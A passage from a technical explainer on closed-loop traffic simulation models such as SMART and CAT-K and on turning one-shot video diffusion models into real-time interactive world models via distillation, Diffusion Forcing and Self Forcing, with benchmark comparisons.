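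where $S_{<t}$ stands for all earlier positions and $c$ for the map and history. At each step, the car and the world move independently, given the past. An engineer can therefore replace $\pi$ with new driving software and keep the simulated world. If the new software brakes hard at second three, the car behind can see this and brake too. In a one-shot simulation, that car's path would already be final, and it would drive straight into the other one.

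The rule allows diffusion models and models that generate whole trajectories. Such a model can plan all eight seconds, carry out the first second, discard the rest and plan again from the new positions. This takes eight calls instead of one, and successive plans may conflict, so a car that has begun to give way may suddenly pull out. SMART meets the requirement easily because it chooses a new motion token every half second.

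Waymo's software can't detect violations, since finished trajectories don't reveal how a model produced them. Staff check the code and papers by hand.

A model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps. It generated its futures open-loop, without feedback, and scored 0.7145 on the 2025 version of the benchmark, compared with 0.7814 for SMART. It trailed the leading models mostly on collisions and driving off the road, which the researchers attribute to errors that build up over the eight seconds. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap isn't all due to feedback.

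### SMART's results

SMART ranked first on the 2024 leaderboard, which also accepts entries from outside the official competition. The competition's winner was *BehaviorGPT*, a model with only 3 million parameters that predicts several moments of movement at a time. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a simulator that instead moves cars by hand-written rules.

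| Simulator | Realism score (2024 version) |
|---|---|
| SMART, 101 million parameters | 0.7614 |
| SMART, 7 million parameters | 0.7591 |
| BehaviorGPT | 0.7473 |
| SMART, trained only on NuPlan | 0.7210 |
| VBD, a diffusion model | 0.7200 |
| SUMO | 0.653 |

The NuPlan result is the most surprising, because that version of SMART matched VBD without being trained on Waymo's data or on any data from the areas where Waymo recorded it.

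A model that predicts the recorded path accurately doesn't necessarily simulate traffic realistically. On the 2023 version of the benchmark, a motion-forecasting model called QCNeXt had the smallest distance between the recorded path and the nearest simulated one, 1.08 metres on average. SMART's distance was larger, at 1.75 metres, but it scored higher for realism, with 0.6587 to QCNeXt's 0.4538.

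Wu and colleagues also trained models of four sizes, from 1 million to 101 million parameters, on a billion motion tokens. The test loss $L$ (the part that better prediction could remove) fell with the number of parameters $X$ according to

$$\log L = -0.157 \log X + 1.52.$$

Ten times as many parameters therefore cut this loss by about 30%. Four models are a small sample for fitting a scaling law, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into better rollouts. The largest model is 14 times the size of the 7-million-parameter model, but its realism score is only 0.0023 higher.

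SMART is fast because it caches its results for earlier steps. In their text, Wu and colleagues report 5 to 20 milliseconds per step, with an average below 10, but their comparison of model sizes ranges from 10 milliseconds for the smallest model to 47 for the largest. Even 47 milliseconds is less than a tenth of the half second that each step simulates. GameNGen takes about as long to generate one twentieth of a second.

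### Training on the model's own rollouts

SMART trains on recorded or slightly altered paths, so it still has exposure bias. DAgger would require corrections from the recorded drivers, who can't be asked. The recording can provide the corrections instead, as in the work of Venkatraman and colleagues, as long as the rollout stays close to it.

In traffic, a rollout can often differ from the recording and still be reasonable. Suppose the recorded car turned left at a junction, and the model gives a 60% chance to going straight on and 30% to turning left. If the rollout goes straight on, the recorded position is soon far off to the side, and the model would learn to swerve across the junction towards it, even though going straight on was a reasonable choice. When Zhang and colleagues trained SMART on rollouts sampled from its five most likely tokens, its realism score fell from 0.7581 to 0.6478.

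Their solution is called CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". At each step, the rollout considers the $K$ tokens that the model finds likeliest and takes the one that ends closest to the recorded position:

$$c_t = \underset{c \,\in\, \text{top-}K}{\arg\min}\; d\big(f(s_t, x_c), \hat s_{t+1}\big), \qquad \hat c_t = \underset{c \,\in\, V}{\arg\min}\; d\big(f(s_t, x_c), \hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $f(s_t, x_c)$ is the position that token $c$ leads to from the current position $s_t$, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the next recorded position and $d$ is the distance between them. The left formula gives the token for the rollout, and the right one gives the training target, chosen from the whole vocabulary $V$. At the junction, the rollout turns left because "left" is the likely token that ends closest to the recorded position. If none of the likely tokens turns sharply enough, the car swings a little wide,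 and the model learns to steer back. The model is therefore trained to correct its own small errors, but not to undo a different but reasonable decision.

The value of $K$ determines how far the rollout can drift from the recording. With $K = 1$, the car always follows the model's most probable token. With $K$ equal to the vocabulary size, it follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, which is ordinary teacher forcing.

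| Further training of the same model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| Recorded history | 0.7590 |
| Rollouts, $K = 1$ | 0.6361 |
| Rollouts, $K = 5$ | 0.7423 |
| Rollouts, $K = 16$ | 0.7604 |
| Rollouts, $K = 32$ | 0.7616 |
| Rollouts, $K = 64$ | 0.7602 |

On the 2024 leaderboard, a 7-million-parameter SMART with CAT-K training scored 0.7702, overtaking the 101-million version. Most of its 0.011 gain over the original small model came from other changes, such as longer training, with which Zhang and colleagues reached 0.7671 without CAT-K. CAT-K added the remaining 0.003 or so, which is still more than Wu and colleagues gained from using 14 times as many parameters.

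The benefit was larger for a model that controls only one car and always takes its most likely action. CAT-K with $K = 3$ reduced the car's collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2% and its off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. Training with $K = 1$ also reduced collisions but raised the off-road rate to 1.4%.

### Training on the benchmark score

CAT-K still trains a model to imitate recordings, so it penalizes a collision only as a departure from the recorded path. Pei and colleagues added reinforcement learning to penalize such events more directly. Their model, SMART-R1, generates complete rollouts and receives the benchmark's realism score as its reward. Training makes rollouts that score above 0.77 more likely and those below it less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A round of CAT-K training before and after this stage keeps the behaviour close to the recordings.

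On a sample of scenes, CAT-K training alone scored 0.7734 and the full sequence 0.7746. Two rounds of CAT-K without the reinforcement learning in between scored 0.7730, so the gain didn't come from longer training. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms made the model worse, and PPO lowered the score to 0.7611. *RLFTSim* (2026) also fine-tunes a small SMART model with the realism score as its reward.

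These gains are small, and the score is weaker evidence of quality once a model has trained on it, because the model can learn to raise the score without producing better traffic. However, SMART-R1's scores for collisions, driving off the road and red lights all improved slightly on the test scenes.

### Diffusion rivals

The main alternative to motion tokens is to generate all road users' future paths together by diffusion, as VBD does. In a closed loop, this is slow if the model has to denoise a new plan from scratch after every step. *SceneDiffuser* (2024), from Waymo, instead keeps its last prediction of the coming seconds and refines it a little at each step. The paper reports that this takes 16 times fewer network passes per step and makes the rollouts more realistic. The method resembles rolling diffusion and may be similarly slow to react when another car does something unexpected.

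Pei and colleagues argue that diffusion simulators are inefficient and get worse over long periods, and that this is why research has shifted towards tokens. The leaderboard results on Waymo's benchmark support them on realism over eight seconds. But the benchmark supplies the starting scene and ignores any vehicle that arrives later, so it leaves out much of what SceneDiffuser is for. SceneDiffuser can also generate a starting scene, add vehicles to a recorded one and follow constraints that the user sets. Its successor, SceneDiffuser++, simulates whole cities, including traffic lights.

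*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026), another diffusion simulator, argues against leaving out sensor data because boxes on a map don't show why drivers behave as they do. For example, a driver may slow down because a wall hides a side street, but SMART's input doesn't include the wall. AutoWorld first uses laser scans to predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, then generates paths that fit this prediction. On NuPlan data, it scored 8.14 for collisions, compared with 36.93 for SceneDiffuser (lower is better). The comparison did not include SMART.

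### The leaderboard today

Waymo changed the scoring in 2025, partly to include red lights, so newer scores aren't comparable with those from 2024. SMART-R1 ranked first with 0.7858 when Pei and colleagues submitted it that year. The small SMART model scored 0.7846 with CAT-K and 0.7814 without it. The eight models they listed scored within 0.0044 of each other, and four were SMART or fine-tuned versions of it. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard still accepts entries.

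Such small differences are weak evidence of which simulator is best for testing a car. *RLFTSim* explains that, by default, the score covers only the self-driving car and up to eight selected road users, so a crash between two others doesn't count directly. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a separate test that counts abnormal events among all moving road users.

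A model can simulate traffic more realistically than another and still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART after CAT-K training with agents that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored higher for realism, 0.755 to 0.725, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its trips.

The newest work, *Hi-FLoop* (Fan and Han, 2026), returns to the problem of road users who choose independently. Its simulator selects one of eight overall plans for the scene at the start, and every road user follows that plan for all 16 half-second steps while adjusting the details. Getting a whole scene right is harder than getting each road user right separately. The average error over eight seconds was 0.88 metres when each road user could be matched with whichever of the eight futures fit it best, and 2.05 metres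 when a single future had to fit everyone.

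## How is a one-shot video model turned into one that responds in real time?

Most developers of interactive video models start from a finished one-shot model such as Wan, which has already learned what streets and faces look like and how people and water move, and then change how it generates video. In *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) converted a one-shot model in about two days on 64 H100 chips, using around 400,000 videos. Many later projects have built on the result, CausVid. A full conversion adds inputs for the user's actions, hides future frames from the network, cuts the number of denoising steps, and caches information from past frames.

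### Adding the controls

CausVid was trained only to generate video from text. It can also start from an image or restyle an incoming video, and the user can change the prompt while the video is running, but it has no separate input for camera moves or key presses. Developers who want camera control usually train the model for it before the conversion, while it still generates whole clips. *minWM* (2026), an open-source toolkit for these conversions, fine-tunes Wan and HunyuanVideo 1.5 on videos with known camera paths. The attention calculation between any two frames includes how the camera moved or turned between them, so the network can account for a left turn since an earlier frame.

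Suitable training videos are hard to find. *minWM* first used a dataset whose camera paths had been estimated by software, but the models didn't learn reliable control, perhaps because the estimates were too noisy. Training worked with videos rendered along chosen camera paths through 3D reconstructions of real scenes, or with videos generated by another world model. HunyuanVideo still ignored camera commands after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, began to respond at around 5,000 and followed them well at 8,000.

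### Hiding the future

CausVid generates chunks of five latent frames, which decode into 16 video frames. With chunk size $k = 5$, latent frame $i$ can draw on latent frame $j$ only if

$$\lfloor j/k \rfloor \le \lfloor i/k \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Counting from zero, frame 7 can draw on frames 0 to 9, including two later frames in its own chunk, but not on frame 10. The rest of the network keeps its structure, so the pretrained weights still fit.

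The one-shot model learned its weights with later frames always available. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary diffusion training to fine-tune a version with those frames masked, its frame-quality score fell from 62.7 to 60.1, and the picture decayed quickly during a rollout. The model also still needed many denoising steps. Distillation helped with both the loss of quality and the number of steps.

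### Distribution matching distillation

The obvious way to distil a video model is to make the student copy the teacher's output for the same starting noise. Distribution matching distillation, or DMD, only requires the student's videos to have the same distribution as real ones. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, introduced it for images. It minimizes the KL divergence

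$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log p_{\text{gen}}(x) - \log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of the student's videos and $p_{\text{data}}$ that of real ones.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for a video, but training needs only the gradient. The *score* of a distribution, $s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$, is the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises its probability fastest. If the student has weights $\theta$ and turns random noise into a video $x$, the gradient is

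$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{gen}}(x) - s_{\text{data}}(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes each generated video in the direction $s_{\text{data}} - s_{\text{gen}}$, towards what is common in real videos and away from what is common in the student's videos.

Two diffusion models estimate the two scores, and both start as copies of the pretrained one-shot model. One stays frozen and estimates $s_{\text{data}}$. The other estimates $s_{\text{gen}}$ and keeps training on the student's latest videos, because their distribution changes as the student learns. Each round of training goes as follows:

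1. The student generates a video $x$.
2. The program mixes in noise at a random level $\tau$, giving $x^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)x + \tau\epsilon$.
3. Both diffusion models estimate the clean video from the noisy one. Call their estimates $D_{\text{data}}$ and $D_{\text{gen}}$.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to move its video in the direction of $D_{\text{data}} - D_{\text{gen}}$.
5. The second diffusion model trains on the student's video.

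Step 4 works because a diffusion model's score is $-\big(x^{(\tau)} - (1-\tau)D\big)/\tau^2$. When we subtract one score from the other, the noisy video cancels out:

$$s_{\text{data}} - s_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1-\tau}{\tau^2}\,\big(D_{\text{data}} - D_{\text{gen}}\big).$$

A poor student model may generate videos that look nothing like real ones, which makes the data score useless. Adding noise fixes this by spreading out the distributions of real and generated videos until they overlap.

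Suppose real doors in DOOM have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the student's doors average 110 with the same spread. The score of a normal distribution is the mean minus $x$, divided by the variance. Ignoring the added noise, the push on a door of brightness $x$ is

$$\frac{100 - x}{100} - \frac{110 - x}{100} = -0.1.$$

Every door gets the same push toward lower brightness, even one with a brightness of 95. The push stops once the averages match, and the doors keep their natural variety. With the data score alone, the push would continue until every door had a brightness of exactly 100.

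### Why the teacher can use later frames

The frozen model is the teacher, and it receives only finished videos from the student. The student can therefore generate chunk by chunk under a causal mask while both diffusion models use bidirectional attention over the whole clip.

In the earlier basketball example, suppose the student generates a throw that is too flat for the way the ball lands. The teacher's estimate uses both the throw and the landing, so it can correct both. Over many clips, the student learns to generate throws that it can follow with a suitable landing. It always generates the throw without access to the landing, and it doesn't need the teacher after training.

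Before DMD, Yin and colleagues add a short copying stage to make training more stable. The teacher denoises 1,000 clips, and the student learns to jump from points along the way straight to the result. They tested each part separately:

| Model | Temporal quality | Frame quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original one-shot model | 94.6 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Student, copying only | 92.9 | 48.1 | 25.3 |
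| Student, DMD only, bidirectional teacher | 93.4 | 60.6 | 29.4 |
| Student, copying, then DMD with a causal teacher | 91.9 | 61.7 | 28.2 |
| Student, copying, then DMD with a bidirectional teacher | 94.7 | 64.4 | 30.1 |

The causal teacher gave worse results because it drifted, and the student learned to drift too.

According to *Causal Forcing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhu group behind *Astra*), however, a bidirectional teacher causes problems in the copying stage. If a half-denoised frame could show a monster on either the left or the right, the teacher uses later frames to settle which, but the student has to predict the same frame without them. Under a squared-error loss, the student's best prediction is the average, a faint monster on each side. DMD avoids this problem because it doesn't train the student to match one particular answer.

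They first train a slow causal model for the student to copy, then use the bidirectional teacher for DMD as before. This raised a score for the amount of motion from 57 to 68 compared with the published Self Forcing model, which copies from a bidirectional teacher. The total score on VBench, a standard set of video quality tests, rose only from 83.74 to 84.04. They also report a gain in motion from 24 to 68 over a version of Self Forcing that they retrained, but that version did far worse than the published one, so the gain from 57 to 68 is the safer estimate.

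### From 219 seconds to 1.3

CausVid denoises each chunk in four steps, using cached keys and values from earlier chunks. Yin and colleagues timed it and the original model on one H100, using ten-second clips of 120 frames at 640 by 352 pixels. CausVid produced its first frames after 1.3 seconds and generated 9.4 frames a second, compared with 219.2 seconds and 0.6 frames a second for the original model. In 87 side-by-side ratings, people liked its videos about as much as the original model's.

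This was still slightly too slow for live use, because ten seconds of video at 12 frames a second took nearly 13 seconds to generate. The student model in *Causal Forcing*, based on the smallest version of Wan, generates 17 frames a second, just above Wan's playback speed of 16.

*minWM* separately measures how working in chunks and using fewer denoising steps affect the wait for the first frame of a 77-frame video. The measurements used one A800 chip and exclude the autoencoder's time.

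| Version | Wan 2.1 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, many steps | 269 s | 771 s |
| Chunk by chunk, many steps | 28.7 s | 81.0 s |
| Chunk by chunk, four steps | 1.14 s | 3.45 s |

Generating in chunks makes the wait about nine times shorter, which is plausible because the first chunk holds a fifth of the clip's latent frames and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length. For Wan, using fewer steps then shortens the wait by a further factor of roughly 25. This is what we'd expect if the slow version takes 50 steps with two network passes each, as Wan normally does, and the fast one takes four steps with one pass each.

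### Chunk size and the delay after a key press

The chunk size also limits how quickly the model can respond to the player. Suppose a model generates 24 frames a second, shows each chunk as soon as it is ready, and reads the keyboard only when it starts a new chunk. A chunk of $n$ frames takes $n/24$ seconds to generate. If the player presses a key just before a chunk starts, the effect appears after that time, but if the player presses it just after the start, the current chunk has to finish first and the delay is twice as long.

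| Frames per chunk | Shortest delay | Longest delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 s | 0.33 s | 0.25 s |
| 16 | 0.67 s | 1.33 s | 1.0 s |
| 120 (a whole five-second clip) | 5 s | 10 s | 7.5 s |

Models differ in how many frames they generate at once, from a whole clip for a one-shot model extended clip by clip to a single frame for GameNGen. With 16-frame chunks, a player who steps back from a monster waits an average of one second to see the step. This delay is too long for a shooter but may be fine for a slow walk through a landscape.

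Smaller chunks make the model feed back its own output more often, so errors have more chances to compound. When Zhu and colleagues cut the chunk size from three latent frames to one, the VBench total fell slightly, from 84.04 to 83.75, but the score for following instructions fell from 56 to 42.

*Causal Forcing++* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) largely overcame this while halving the number of denoising steps to two. Its model generates one latent frame at a time, produces its first frame in half the time of the four-step version with larger chunks, and scores 0.1 higher on VBench. The main change is the use of consistency distillation in the copying stage. The student learns to produce matching outputs at two neighbouring noise levels, which takes one teacher step per example instead of a full path of around 48. This reduced the stage from about 11,600 GPU hours to 2,900.

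The autoencoder can also set a minimum delay. CausVid's decoder needs all five latent frames of a chunk before it can output any pixels, so smaller chunks wouldn't have made the model respond sooner. Yin and colleagues estimate that a frame-by-frame autoencoder could cut the delay by another factor of ten.

### Adversarial post-training

*Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces generation to a single network pass per latent frame without using DMD. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell real videos from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. DMD also trains a second network alongside the student, but its standard of realism comes from the pretrained teacher rather than from comparison with real footage.

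The 8-billion-parameter generator first learns next-frame prediction from recorded video, then goes through consistency distillation and finally adversarial training. In this last stage, it generates from its own earlier frames, as it will in use. A version trained on recorded frames throughout began to drift within a few frames.

| | CausVid | Adversarial post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5 billion | 8 billion |
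| Denoising passes per chunk | 4 | 1 |
| Video frames per chunk | 16 | 4 |
| Resolution | 640 × 352 | 736 × 416 |
| Wait for the first frames | 1.30 s | 0.16 s |
| Frames per second on one H100 | 9.4 | 24.8 |

This is about 3.6 times as many pixels per second as CausVid produces, and the network is larger. Lin and colleagues gain part of this speed by feeding each finished frame in together with the noise for the next one, which avoids the usual extra pass to store clean keys and values.

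Separate versions of the model were trained to follow a camera path or a person's pose. The camera version followed the path's position more closely than the best earlier system tested (an error of 0.119 compared with 0.153) but was slightly worse on rotation. One-step generation also produces visible defects, which can stay on screen for a long time, partly because the discriminator rewards consistency from frame to frame and a defect that suddenly disappears makes the video less consistent.

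### Should the past stay frozen?

The causal models above never change a frame's cached keys and values. Rui and colleagues argue in *BiWM* that this makes mistakes permanent, so their model re-encodes recent frames with every new chunk to correct them.

BiWM also needs less training, because the pretrained network already works with bidirectional attention. *minWM* has four stages: camera control, causal training, copying and DMD. BiWM needs only camera control and DMD, which take about 300 training steps in total, compared with roughly 11,000 for the Wan version of *minWM*. Simpler controls account for some of the reduction. BiWM sorts camera movements into 81 types and describes each in words, such as "Camera moves forward", which the model can already take as text input.

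The argument about errors is plausible, but I expect the correction to be limited because the finished latent frames go back into the network unchanged. A door that came out too wide is still too wide in the input, and the network can only learn to interpret it differently, for instance by giving it less weight when it generates the next frame. Recomputing the past also takes time. With a visible history of four chunks, each pass would have to process five chunks of tokens instead of one.

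The evidence so far is a set of example videos. In one, a causal model's street scene fades into a washed-out blur, but that model also used a different kind of camera control, so the attention may not be the cause. Attention may also not explain the reported near-total lack of camera control in real-world footage with *minWM*. The *minWM* team had trouble with estimated camera paths too, and sorting movements into 81 types may just hide the noise in the estimates. Rui and colleagues leave a direct comparison with causal models to future work and present BiWM as a complement to *minWM*.

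### What distillation can lose

A fast student model can produce sharp video and still be a worse world model than its teacher. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Wonder* that it can lose controllability, diversity and memory.

The model can lose control of the camera during DMD training. In one reported case, the camera moved faster and faster, left the requested path, and eventually the scene blurred or collapsed. A likely explanation is that the difference between the two scores DMD uses to correct the model mostly reflects fine detail such as edges and textures, while a camera move shifts the layout of the whole picture. Once the camera is far off course, the video is also unlike anything in the teacher's training data, so the teacher's corrections become unreliable. The remedy was to add a discriminator that checks the coarse layout against the requested camera path. The model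 also received the path as a picture of an artificial 3D grid, rendered from the moving camera's viewpoint.

The loss of diversity comes from the KL divergence that DMD minimizes, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$. Suppose half of all real doors are red and half are blue, and the student draws only red ones. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$, a modest penalty for leaving out half the data, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{gen}})$ would be infinite. The gradient may not correct the omission either, because the score near a red door depends on how probability changes between similar red doors, which is the same whether red doors make up half the data or all of it. Adding noise helps only if there is enough to blur the two colours together.

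Yin, Gharbi and colleagues countered this in their original image model by also making the student copy some of the teacher's outputs. CausVid doesn't do this during DMD, and its videos were less varied than its teacher's. BiWM adds losses that tie the student to real videos and to samples from the teacher. In an example without them, the video turned hazy and almost stopped moving. Xu and colleagues instead give the student more capacity by using one network for the first denoising step, another for the second and a third for the last two. This adds no passes, but the system has to hold three 14-billion-parameter networks.

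A student model that keeps only a recent window of frames to stay fast loses access to earlier ones. Wonder stores the keys and values of everything it has generated but uses only a few chunks at a time: the first one, the last two, and the older chunks that best match the current one. The student trains with random parts of its history hidden so that it learns to work from this partial history.

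Wonder generates 16 frames a second in chunks of two latent frames, or eight video frames, so a key press should take between half a second and a second to affect the video. On 1,000 test images with five camera paths each, its rotation error was 0.078, compared with 0.116 for the best of five rival systems, and its position error was 0.013, compared with 0.017. The rivals also differ from Wonder in training data and network size, so these results don't show how much each remedy contributes.

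## Which training methods reduce drift, and by how much?

Models drift less when they train on frames they generated themselves, because they have to work from such frames in use. The size of the reduction is harder to establish. Papers use different models, videos and scores, so the best evidence comes from comparisons within a single paper. Adding noise to recorded frames, as GameNGen does, is simpler, but tests have given conflicting results on whether it helps in general.

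### A separate noise level for every frame

GameNGen adds the same amount of noise to all its context frames and learns to predict only the next frame. Diffusion Forcing (Chen et al.) gives every frame its own random noise level and trains the network to remove the noise from all of them at once. Suppose four frames have noise levels of 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.5. The network restores the fourth frame from its noisy version, a nearly clean first frame, an almost unrecognisable second frame and a clean third frame. Each frame is both a target and context for later frames.

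If $\tau_k$ is the noise level of frame $k$, the loss for a clip of $T$ frames is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\sum_{k=1}^{T} \left\| \epsilon_k - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(x_k^{(\tau_k)},\, \tau_k,\, x_{<k}^{(\tau_{<k})}\right) \right\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the noise in frame $k$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it.

Chen and colleagues treat noise as a partial mask, where level 0 leaves a frame fully visible and level 1 hides it. Training with random levels therefore teaches the network to continue a video from any selection of past frames, at any quality. They prove that, under suitable conditions, training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood of the recorded sequences at every combination of noise levels. One such combination is a clean history followed by pure noise, which is the starting point for each new frame of a rollout. But the proof covers only recorded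 videos, so it gives no guarantee for histories the model generated.

The first version used a recurrent network, and its video rollouts stayed stable beyond the length of the training clips, where the baselines diverged. The same network can also follow different schedules without retraining, either finishing each frame before starting the next or working on several at once, as in rolling diffusion.

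### Do noisy recordings work better than clean ones?

The strongest evidence for Diffusion Forcing comes from *MIRA* (*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*), a July 2026 study by Hu, Volhejn and colleagues. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on four-second clips of Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. One model used teacher forcing and the other Diffusion Forcing. After four seconds of rollout, the FID was 32.5 with teacher forcing and 10.7 with Diffusion Forcing. Over five minutes, the Diffusion Forcing model's score stayed flat, while the teacher-forced model's rose to about ten times as high.

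Other papers found much smaller differences, and some favour teacher forcing. Two examples are *Self Forcing* (Huang and colleagues) and *LIVE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *LIVE*, which is by a different group, trained the same network by both methods.

| Test | Score | Teacher forcing | Diffusion Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket League, 4 seconds (*MIRA*) | FID, lower is better | 32.5 | 10.7 |
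| Text-to-video, 5 seconds, in chunks (Self Forcing) | VBench, higher is better | 83.58 | 82.95 |
| Text-to-video, 5 seconds, frame by frame (Self Forcing) | VBench, higher is better | 80.34 | 77.24 |
| Minecraft, 200 frames (LIVE) | PSNR, higher is better | 12.10 | 12.34 |
| Game-engine scenes, 400 frames or more (LIVE) | PSNR, higher is better | 11.80 | 11.02 |

The *MIRA* result may overstate the effect of the noise. Hu and colleagues describe teacher forcing as learning to predict a single frame from clean history, whereas Diffusion Forcing learns from every frame in the clip. Each clip has 40 latent frames, and both models trained on the same number of clips, so the Diffusion Forcing model may have had up to 40 times as many training targets. Teacher forcing in the Self Forcing paper doesn't have this disadvantage, because a mask lets the network learn from all frames in parallel. Hu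 and colleagues also add some noise to past frames during rollouts by default. If they did so for the teacher-forced model, it had to predict frames from noisy history after training only on clean history.

It is also unclear whether noise helps during generation. Po and colleagues made 50-second videos with a Diffusion Forcing model and found that adding noise to the history made image quality fall faster. In *MIRA*, noise made little difference to most models, but it kept one model's quality from collapsing in long rollouts.

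That fragile model differed from the others in its autoencoder, which affected drift considerably. Hu and colleagues built their main autoencoder on DINOv3, a network pretrained to recognise image content, and kept its weights fixed. An encoder trained from scratch reproduced recorded frames more sharply, with a PSNR of 32.2 compared with 29.7. But the world model that used it had twice the FID after four seconds, and its FID rose 1.7 times as much over five minutes. Hu and colleagues attribute this to DINOv3 giving similar scenes similar latent frames, so that a slightly wrong prediction is still a valid scene and the next step can absorb the error. In the error recursion, this would reduce $L$ without changing how the world model is trained.

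The finished *MIRA* model has 5 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 hours of play. Its image quality held steady for five minutes, the longest span over which Hu and colleagues measured it, and they report rollouts that ran for hours without collapsing. Diffusion Forcing on short clips can evidently be enough to keep long rollouts stable. However, the model rarely has to deal with an unfamiliar scene, because the task has only three arenas and a single computer program drives every car.

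### From scheduled sampling to Self Forcing

Training a model on its own output predates video diffusion. Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling for recurrent networks in 2015. At each step of a training sequence, the next input is chosen at random from the recorded word and the word the model just predicted. Early in training it is nearly always the recorded word, but predicted words gradually replace the recorded ones.

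The training target is still the next word in the recording, which may no longer fit what the model has written. For example, if the recording is "the door opened" and the model has written "the monster", it is still trained to write "opened" next. SMART had the same problem, and CAT-K solved it by keeping the rollout close to the recording.

Self Forcing avoids the problem by comparing whole generated clips with the distribution of real ones, so it doesn't need a recording that matches each rollout. Huang and colleagues start from the smallest version of Wan 2.1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and first teach it to work with a causal mask and few denoising steps. Each round of Self Forcing then goes as follows:

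1. The program picks a number of denoising steps between one and four at random and uses it for the whole clip.
2. The model denoises the first chunk of three latent frames from pure noise.
3. The program stores the finished chunk's keys and values in the cache.
4. The model generates the next chunk using the cache, and so on until it has seven chunks, or five seconds of video.
5. A loss compares the whole clip with real video, usually through distribution matching distillation (DMD), and the program updates the model's weights.

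A full clip takes up to 28 denoising steps, and storing all their intermediate results would take too much memory. The program therefore computes gradients only for the last step of each chunk. It varies the number of steps per chunk from one to four between clips, so that each of the four steps is sometimes last and gets trained. Only a quarter of the training clips use all four steps, so the history in training is often somewhat cruder than when the model is in use.

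The program also blocks gradients from passing through the cache. If a door in chunk 5 looks wrong because of something in chunk 2, the correction changes how the model generates chunk 5 but not how it generates chunk 2. Huang and colleagues accept that this may limit what the model learns about long-range connections.

### Why the loss changes which mistakes matter

Huang and colleagues describe their loss as judging the whole video where teacher forcing judges single frames. The chain rule shows a more specific difference. With $p$ for real videos and $p_\theta$ for generated ones, the KL divergence between whole clips splits into one term per frame:

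$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<k}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_k \mid x_{<k})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<k}\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})\,\|\,p(x_k \mid x_{<k})\big)\Big].$$

Teacher forcing approximately minimizes the upper sum, so it also matches whole clips, but it averages the error over recorded histories. DMD minimizes the lower sum, which averages over histories that the model generates. If the model often blurs doors, blurred doors therefore count heavily in the lower sum, though they hardly affect the upper one. Reversing the direction of the divergence also means that DMD penalizes a model very little for drawing only red doors, so the reduction in drift and the loss of diversity have the same cause.

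CausVid also uses DMD, but it trains on clips the model generates from noised recordings. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss then corrects a distribution the model never produces in use.

### What Self Forcing achieves

Huang and colleagues ran the clearest test, training the same base model in several ways. They tested each version generating three latent frames at a time and just one at a time. Generating one at a time triples the number of times the model feeds back its own output.

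| Training | VBench, in chunks | VBench, frame by frame | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Forcing | 82.95 | 77.24 | −5.71 |
| Teacher forcing | 83.58 | 80.34 | −3.24 |
| Diffusion Forcing with DMD | 82.76 | 80.56 | −2.20 |
| Teacher forcing with DMD | 82.32 | 78.12 | −4.20 |
| Self Forcing with DMD | 84.31 | 84.26 | −0.05 |

Only Self Forcing kept its score when the number of feedback steps tripled, which is good evidence that it reduces compounding errors within the five-second clips. Two alternatives to DMD, including adversarial training, worked nearly as well, so the benefit seems to come more from the rollouts than from DMD. Self Forcing beat the published CausVid model, which scored 81.20, by 3.11 points. Its 1.55-point lead over Diffusion Forcing with DMD is a fairer estimate of the gain when generating in chunks, because that baseline is close to CausVid's method under equal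 conditions.

Self Forcing took little compute to train. The DMD version took about 1.5 hours on 64 H100 chips (96 chip-hours), not counting the preparation of the base model. Each training round took about as long as a round of teacher forcing, even though Self Forcing has to generate chunks one after another. Teacher forcing needs a special attention mask that slows training, while Self Forcing can use faster standard code.

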